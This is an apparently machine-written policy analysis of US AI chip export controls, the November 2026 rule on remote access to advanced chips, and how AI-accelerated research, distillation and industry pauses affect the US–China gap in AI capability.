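Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, took nearly the opposite view. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, describes him and others in the industry as treating self-improving AI as one more step in normal development. In their view, tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones.

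Huang had already called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, according to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. He said they had given Chinese companies the spirit, energy and government support to develop faster, and that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years.

Nvidia has as clear an interest as Anthropic. In the same remarks, Huang said the controls had cost the company billions of dollars, and he valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2026. Nvidia's fall in market share is also weak evidence for his claim, because a ban on a company's best products reduces its share even if local rivals make no technical progress.

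People with no stake in Nvidia's sales make similar arguments. An article in Lawfare argues that three years of restrictions created no lasting gap and pushed China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient set of chips and models. Like other arguments based on close benchmark scores, it doesn't account for how good Chinese models would have been with more chips.

Rhodium Group reduces the dispute to whether full automation of AI research would give the first country to achieve it a decisive lead, or whether its effects would be gradual. If a decisive lead came within two or three years, domestic chips that China can make in quantity only in the 2030s would arrive too late. If the effects were gradual, a stronger Chinese chip industry could harm the United States more than a temporary lead would help it. Someone could accept only half of Huang's position, expecting AI to transform research but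 still doubting that controls will keep China short of chips for long.

### How much does AI speed up research?

Most measures of automation at AI companies show how much work AI does, rather than how much faster models improve. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) gives the figure for Claude's share of Anthropic's code, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the others:

| Measure | Result |
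|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude writes | More than 80% |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| How often Claude made a better research decision than a human | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025 |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own speedup | About 4-fold |
| Technical workers' estimates in a METR survey | 1.4-fold to 2-fold |

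An engineer who merges eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make eight times as many discoveries, and people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore worked out how large the benefit would have to be for progress to sustain itself. In the notation above, their measure of the loop's strength is s/β, and they calculate it by multiplying three numbers:

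1. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so this is about 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one ECI point higher. Nobody has measured this directly.
3. The ECI points gained each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they put at 6.5.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than one. That would require one more ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%. One point is the difference between two consecutive versions of Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

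The actual effect seems smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes research four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, and the loop has a strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the benefit per point is rising. If so, an average over 16 points understates the benefit of the latest ones.

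Their third number, 6.5, may also be too high. It means that ten times more compute adds 15 ECI points, but it comes from comparing different companies' models, so it includes some gains from better methods. Comparisons within the Llama families gave about 9 points for the same increase in compute. Using that figure raises the threshold from 15% to 26% and lowers the strength of the loop to 0.34.

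### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 and based on internal data and staff interviews. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they were a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess is that AI's contribution to research explains much of the speedup.

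How much AI speeds up AI research is very uncertain. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to messy tasks, which are hard to grade automatically. It also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

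Public data support a more sceptical reading. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's index showed no recent speedup, whereas Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. The released models alone could be read as showing one jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, according to thezvi. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds models that Anthropic uses internally. This is a reason to take METR's result seriously, because an outsider would miss the acceleration, but it also means that nearly all of the evidence comes from one company.

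A doubled pace does not prove that the loop sustains itself. In the equation above, when s rises from 0 to 0.5 and β is 1, progress speeds up to a new steady rate and stays there as long as compute keeps growing. To show self-sustaining acceleration, METR would have to find that research kept speeding up with no additional people or chips.

### Do the leader's methods stay with the leader?

A follower doesn't necessarily fall more months behind when the leader speeds up. The next table applies the earlier lag formula to a 16-fold compute deficit, with effective compute normally growing 15-fold a year. For the pace to double while physical compute still grows fivefold a year, effective compute must grow 225-fold a year (15 × 15), so methods must improve 45-fold. The gaps are based on an assumed 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in effective compute.

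| How late new methods reach the follower | Lag at the normal pace | Lag at the doubled pace | Gap at the normal pace | Gap at the doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 12 months | 6 months | 11 points | 11 points |
| 6 months | 15 months | 10 months | 13 points | 18 points |
| 12 months | 17 months | 15 months | 15 points | 26 points |
| Never | 21 months | 21 months | 18 points | 36 points |

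If methods spread, faster AI progress shortens the trailing country's lag in months, even as it widens the gap in capability. A government that wants time to prepare for dangerous capabilities could therefore have less of it, even though its companies are further ahead.

Secrecy matters far more at the faster pace. Whether methods spread at once or never spread makes a difference of 7 points at the normal pace and 25 at the doubled pace. Anthropic seems to act accordingly, since it told METR that it meant its redactions to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

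Some channels are hard to close, though. A Chinese company that can use an American model for its own research gets AI labour that runs on American chips, so its shortage of chips matters less. Anthropic says this is already happening. Distillation also works well for software work, which makes up most of AI research. ChinaTalk reports that programming is where Chinese companies appear to have gained most from American models and where their own models are closest to American ones. One campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba used 151 million exchanges with Claude and targeted software engineering and long tasks.

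Companies can prevent outsiders from distilling their best models by not releasing them. A model that only Anthropic's staff use, for example, can still speed up Anthropic's research. But withholding a model means losing revenue, and thieves could still steal the weights.

### When experiments or hard problems hold back research

The loop could also stall for lack of compute. If more AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments (a low elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute), a million agents will mostly wait for experiment results. This would slow the leader without helping the follower, which can run even fewer experiments.

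Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an improved method works only in a large enough training run. Capability is then min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If automated research produced excellent methods overnight, each developer's capability would rise to T² and stop there until it had more compute. The leader's capability advantage would then be the square of its compute advantage. With 16 times the follower's training compute, it would be 256 times as capable on this scale, compared with 16 times if both had equal methods that worked at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found so many methods of this kind because they had ever more compute to design for. If compute stopped growing, AI might find methods that suit smaller runs.

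By contrast, a lead can fade if AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose two parts of training each account for half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part 10 times as efficient cuts the total to 55%, and making it 1,000 times as efficient cuts it to just over 50%. The leader's gain is therefore limited to a factor of two, or about three months of progress at the normal pace. The follower can later make the same improvement and catch up. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect them in work where results are easy to check, such as writing code that makes chips run faster.

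### What happens when the leader pauses?

Leading companies have begun to slow themselves down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a legal speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Anthropic also keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

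If every leading American company paused for six weeks and Chinese companies kept their pace, a seven-month American lead would shrink by a fifth. A pause by one company would shorten the lead much less. According to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so Anthropic risked its own position more than America's. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that this discourages companies from pausing first, because rivals can use each week to win customers, investors and researchers.

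Chinese companies would probably slow down if all the American ones did. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind, rather than six or seven, if they couldn't learn from American work. As a follower gets closer to a leader that has slowed down, it has less to copy and must rely more on its own research, where a shortage of chips has its full effect. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' compute or automated research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project also expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China.

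Delaying the release of a finished model has a different effect from delaying its development. If American companies release each model six months later but keep working, Chinese companies also have to wait six months longer to distill it. ChinaTalk expects this to maintain the true gap or even widen it, although China would appear to be catching up if only public models were compared.

Export controls affect how much a government can slow AI development at home without falling behind. Rhodium Group describes the view that the United States can pace its own development only if controls slow China at the same time, and Amodei calls for both pacing and controls. Someone who thinks automated research is dangerous may therefore value a compute lead because it gives companies time to work on safety, even if they would never use the lead to get further ahead.

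A waiting period slows the loop because a better model starts speeding up research later. Suppose a company takes 120 days to go from one model to a successor that the first helped build. A 14-day wait would then slow each round by about 10%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 33% to 43%. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait.

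## How much delay does the November 2026 rental rule buy under different assumptions?

If BIS enforces it well, the November 2026 rule on rented chips could set back China's supply of compute by six months or more by the end of 2028. It would set back Chinese models by less, probably two or three months, because their developers would keep improving their methods. Both figures are forecasts. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already rent chips to Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence.

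### What the rule requires

Earlier controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips, but BIS had advised that its export rules did not cover computing capacity provided as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know that it will give companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to a "significant volume" of computing power.

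The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of processing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). ChinaTalk equates this with about 760 H100s. At peak 8-bit speed, a cluster of that size could perform the 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in about 32 days, though a real run would take a few months. A run the size of GPT-5's would take more than 16 months at peak speed and two or three times as long in practice. The threshold therefore allows experiments and models like Moonshot's from 2025, but not a new flagship.

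Chips in separate data centres count together if the operator links them to share work. A Chinese company could apparently still rent several unconnected clusters, each just below the threshold. That would suit the generation step of RL much better than pretraining, because groups of chips work independently in that step.

Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also covers compute that a third party uses to train or supply models for Chinese companies. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier has to treat the refusal as a warning sign. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers, according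 to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. Companies that use the exemption must report it, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, according to ChinaTalk, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this gap.

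Data centres that served Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case and hasn't stated what factors it will consider, so it could approve most of them or almost none without changing the rule's text.

Two other parts of the rule affect China's supply of chips. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. BIS also narrowed the ways chip factories can show that a Chinese customer's design doesn't need a licence.

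As of early December 2026 the rule was in force, but BIS was accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it. It may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such access. Enforcement is also uncertain because, according to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it.

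### ChinaTalk's six months

ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026, chips rented abroad supplied a third of China's frontier-usable compute, meaning compute in clusters large enough to train leading models. It puts this share at the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and warns that its numbers are illustrative. In its model, each ten percentage points of the rented compute that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month of compute delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the title of ChinaTalk's analysis thus corresponds to stopping a little over half of the rented compute.

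The share stopped is the largest unknown, and accounts for about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results. It depends on how much rented compute the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much compute leaks through intermediaries. Suppose the rule covers 95% of the rented compute, BIS approves a fifth of that, and 15% of the rest leaks. The rule then stops 65% (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85), which gives a delay of about seven months. If a generous reading of the recommender exemption cuts the coverage to 50%, the rule stops only 34%, and the delay falls to about four months. (ChinaTalk considers the legal coverage nearly complete. The other percentages are invented.)

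The exemption matters so much because a few sites hold most of the chips. Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk. DayOne runs the two largest and gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Even on a strict reading of the exemption, ByteDance could move work for its very large recommender business from China to Johor, then use the chips this frees in China to train models.

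Leakage is also hard to predict. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have reached Chinese users. A rule that relies on data centres to identify their customers will miss some who hide behind such firms. But most of the known overseas compute is in a few buildings, so inspectors would have few sites to visit.

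ChinaTalk says that its model covers compute and not capability, although the title uses the phrase "AI lead". We need to know the returns to compute to convert its six-month estimate for compute into an estimate for model capability.

### Losing today's chips or tomorrow's

In the simplest case, a developer loses a third of its chips overnight and the rest keep growing at the usual rate. It needs 1.5 times its remaining compute to get back to where it was, so

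delay = ln(1.5) / ln(yearly growth)

To calculate the delay in reaching a given level of capability, we replace growth in physical compute with growth in effective compute, which also counts gains from better methods.

| Yearly growth of China's compute | Yearly improvement in methods | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | not counted | 7 months |
| 3-fold | not counted | 4.4 months |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 2.7 months |
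| 3-fold | 3-fold | 2.2 months |

The same loss costs less time when growth is fast, because the developer replaces the missing chips sooner.

This calculation leaves out the chips that Chinese companies would have rented in 2027 and 2028. If rented compute was growing faster than the rest of China's supply, a ban takes away a larger share of the total each year. Some evidence suggests it was. ChinaTalk counts 0.7 million H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and nearby Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. If those chips are part of the 1.2 million, the rented pool more than doubled in ten months.

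The Institute for Progress expects remote access to grow from a quarter of China's total AI compute at the end of 2026 to a third a year later, according to figures Singh cites in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If the rest of China's AI compute doubled in that year, remote compute would have to triple to reach a third.

The next table assumes that Chinese companies start with one unit of rented compute for every two units of other compute, and that the other compute doubles every year. It gives the compute delay for two growth rates of rented compute. In the rows marked "additions only", Chinese companies keep the chips they rent now but can't rent more.

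| Growth of rented compute without the rule | What the rule stops | At once | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | everything | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2-fold a year | additions only | 0 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 3-fold a year | everything | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 3-fold a year | additions only | 0 | 5 months | 9 months |

ChinaTalk's rule of thumb, if it holds that far, gives a delay of 11 or 12 months for a complete stop, close to the ten months in the third row. This shows that a faster-growing rented pool would be enough to produce a delay that long, but it doesn't confirm ChinaTalk's model. The bottom row shows that a government that blocks new clusters can get most of the effect by 2028 without shutting down any existing ones.

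The delay is much shorter if overseas leasing grows more slowly. Before the rule, SemiAnalysis predicted that overseas leasing by China's large cloud companies would double by 2029, according to ChinaTalk. If rented compute only doubled in two years while the rest of China's compute doubled every year, ending all rentals would set China back about four months by the end of 2028. However, the forecast measures leasing in electrical power, and newer chips perform more operations per watt, so rented compute would grow faster than the forecast.

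All of these calculations assume that Chinese companies were using the lost chips and can't replace them, for example with idle chips at home.

### From six months of compute to two or three months of capability

Chinese models would keep improving during a compute delay, because better methods don't have to wait for chips. If g_K is the yearly growth of China's compute and g_A is the yearly improvement in its methods, then

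delay in capability = compute delay × ln g_K / (ln g_K + ln g_A)

If methods improve 3-fold a year, physical compute accounts for 39% of China's progress when compute doubles each year and 50% when it triples. A six-month delay in compute therefore delays Chinese models by 2.3 to 3 months. If methods improve 20-fold a year, as MIRI estimated for developers that are catching up, the delay is 1.1 to 1.6 months. If China's methods stopped improving, the delay would be the full six months.

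We measure how much the rule adds to China's lag behind the United States using American growth rates. A six-month compute delay leaves China with 1.4 times less compute than it would otherwise have if its compute doubles each year, and 1.7 times less if it triples. If American effective compute grows 15-fold a year, this shortfall adds 1.5 to 2.4 months to the lag.

### Rhodium's stricter scenario

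Rhodium Group modelled a broader policy in which the US government enforces the controls on remote access, stops chip smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 exports. In this strict-enforcement scenario, the ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese companies rises from 6 to 12 in 2027. In Rhodium's other scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud companies.

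Rhodium's ratios compare countries, so using them in the lag formula assumes that the ratio between leading laboratories changes by the same factor. With American compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, doubling the ratio adds ln(2) / ln(15) years to the lag, or about three months. The frontier has recently advanced by roughly 15 ECI points a year, so a three-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 4 points. The slope from the Llama models gives a gap of about 3 points.

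The next table gives Rhodium's ratios for both scenarios, with the lag that the formula implies in brackets.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip production | 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 (8.6 months) | 5 (7.1 months) | 3 (4.9 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 (11.0 months) | 17 (12.6 months) | 5 (7.1 months) |

Strict enforcement adds 2.4 months of delay in 2027 compared with the transactional approach. By 2030 it adds more than five months if China's chip factories struggle, but only about two if they do well. The 2030 lags would be longer if American compute were growing less than fivefold a year by then.

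The rental rule doesn't account for all of this gain, since smuggling and H200 licences also contribute. Rhodium Group considers a muddled path between the two scenarios most likely, as the White House worries about Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers gain and lose influence.

### How much do the assumptions matter?

The table below covers two cases, in which China loses a third or half of its compute. It would lose a third if the rule immediately cut off all rented compute that can train leading models. A loss of half corresponds to Rhodium's strict enforcement case. It is also roughly what China would lose by late 2028 under a complete cutoff if its rented compute would otherwise have tripled each year. In the base case, American compute grows fivefold a year, methods improve threefold a year and reach China immediately, and ten times more compute adds 9 ECI points. Each other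 row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Extra lag, a third lost | Extra ECI gap, a third lost | Extra lag, half lost | Extra ECI gap, half lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.8 months | 1.6 points | 3.1 months | 2.7 points |
| American compute only doubles each year | 2.7 months | 1.6 points | 4.6 months | 2.7 points |
| Methods improve 20-fold a year | 1.1 months | 1.6 points | 1.8 months | 2.7 points |
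| American methods never reach China | 3.0 months | 2.7 points | 5.2 months | 4.6 points |
| Ten times more compute adds only 3 ECI points | 1.8 months | 0.5 points | 3.1 months | 0.9 points |
| Distillation always recovers half of the lag | 0.9 months | 0.8 points | 1.5 months | 1.4 points |
| Distillation, which had multiplied China's effective compute by 3.3, ends at the same time | 7.1 months | 6.3 points | 8.4 months | 7.4 points |
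| Chinese companies keep their final training runs at full size | none at first | none at first | none at first | none at first |

Distillation makes the largest difference. If American companies ended it in the same months, the lag would grow by seven or eight months, and most of that increase would not come from limits on chips. The pace at which methods improve matters less, though it could change quickly. If AI research assistants doubled the pace of American progress and new methods still spread immediately, the base-case delay would fall from three months to about one and a half.

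If returns to compute have fallen to 3 ECI points, the rule buys the same number of months but almost no advantage in capability.

As an example of the bottom row, a company that uses 30% of its compute for its flagship run and loses half of its chips can keep that run at full size by cutting everything else by 71%. If it loses a third of its chips, the cut is 48%. Its next model would then look unaffected, but the company would have far fewer chips for experiments and customers, so later models would be worse.

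A company that cuts every use of compute equally would also lose capability from doing less RL, and the ECI slope behind the table doesn't fully capture that loss. On OpenAI's chart for o1, halving RL compute lowers the score on the AIME mathematics test by about 5 percentage points in the middle of the score range.

The effect on inference would be larger. With half the chips, a company can complete half as many tasks with the same model. If its model is also weaker and compensates by reasoning longer, the earlier estimate of that tradeoff implies that it can complete only about a third as many. Under the same assumption, losing just a third of its compute would cut the number roughly in half. The rule could therefore reduce China's use of AI much more than its benchmark scores, provided that BIS applies it to chips that serve customers. ChinaTalk notes that the threshold is low enough to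 cover those chips.

### Early effects on Chinese companies

The first effects concern chips rather than models. ChinaTalk reports these changes:

- In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. If each chip were equal to an H100, the lease would have been about 8% of the rented pool.
- BIS returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s without acting on them. The companies wanted the chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and they would have added about as much compute as the whole rented pool.
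- TSMC and Samsung, which make chips for other companies, began to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to the Financial Times. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, and its model leaves this part of the rule out.

On 23 November the US Commerce Department also put the intermediary Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist, according to Rhodium Group.

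These reports suggest that the government can block new supply, which accounts for most of the effect by 2028 in the calculations above. They provide much less evidence about the clusters that Chinese companies already rent, because the deadline for those licences hasn't passed.

Chinese laboratories seem to depend on chips they can't legally buy. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But his finding can't show whether the chips were rented or smuggled, and the new rule would do little about Blackwells already in China.

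Someone inside Moonshot forecast that, without overseas compute, the interval between the company's major releases would stretch from six months to a year or more. As a rough check, if the company has to wait until it has accumulated enough compute for the model it planned, a doubled interval means about half of its compute is overseas. ChinaTalk estimates a third for China as a whole, though a higher share is plausible for a laboratory without a large cloud business of its own. But this is one person's forecast, and it describes the loss of all overseas compute, which is more than ChinaTalk's headline assumes.

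Z.AI's late flagship is weaker evidence, because American safeguards against distillation had already contributed to the delay. Companies also have reasons to misstate the effect of export controls. A company may blame the controls for a failed training run, or reassure investors by claiming that the controls don't affect it.

Models released before the 17 February deadline will have used compute from before the rule took full effect, so even an honest account of their training would reveal little about the rule's effect. Later releases will reflect the rule, but also tighter limits on distillation and possibly fewer chips from foreign factories. The lags Epoch AI has measured since 2023 range from 4 to 14 months, so an increase of two or three months would be hard to detect in any single release.
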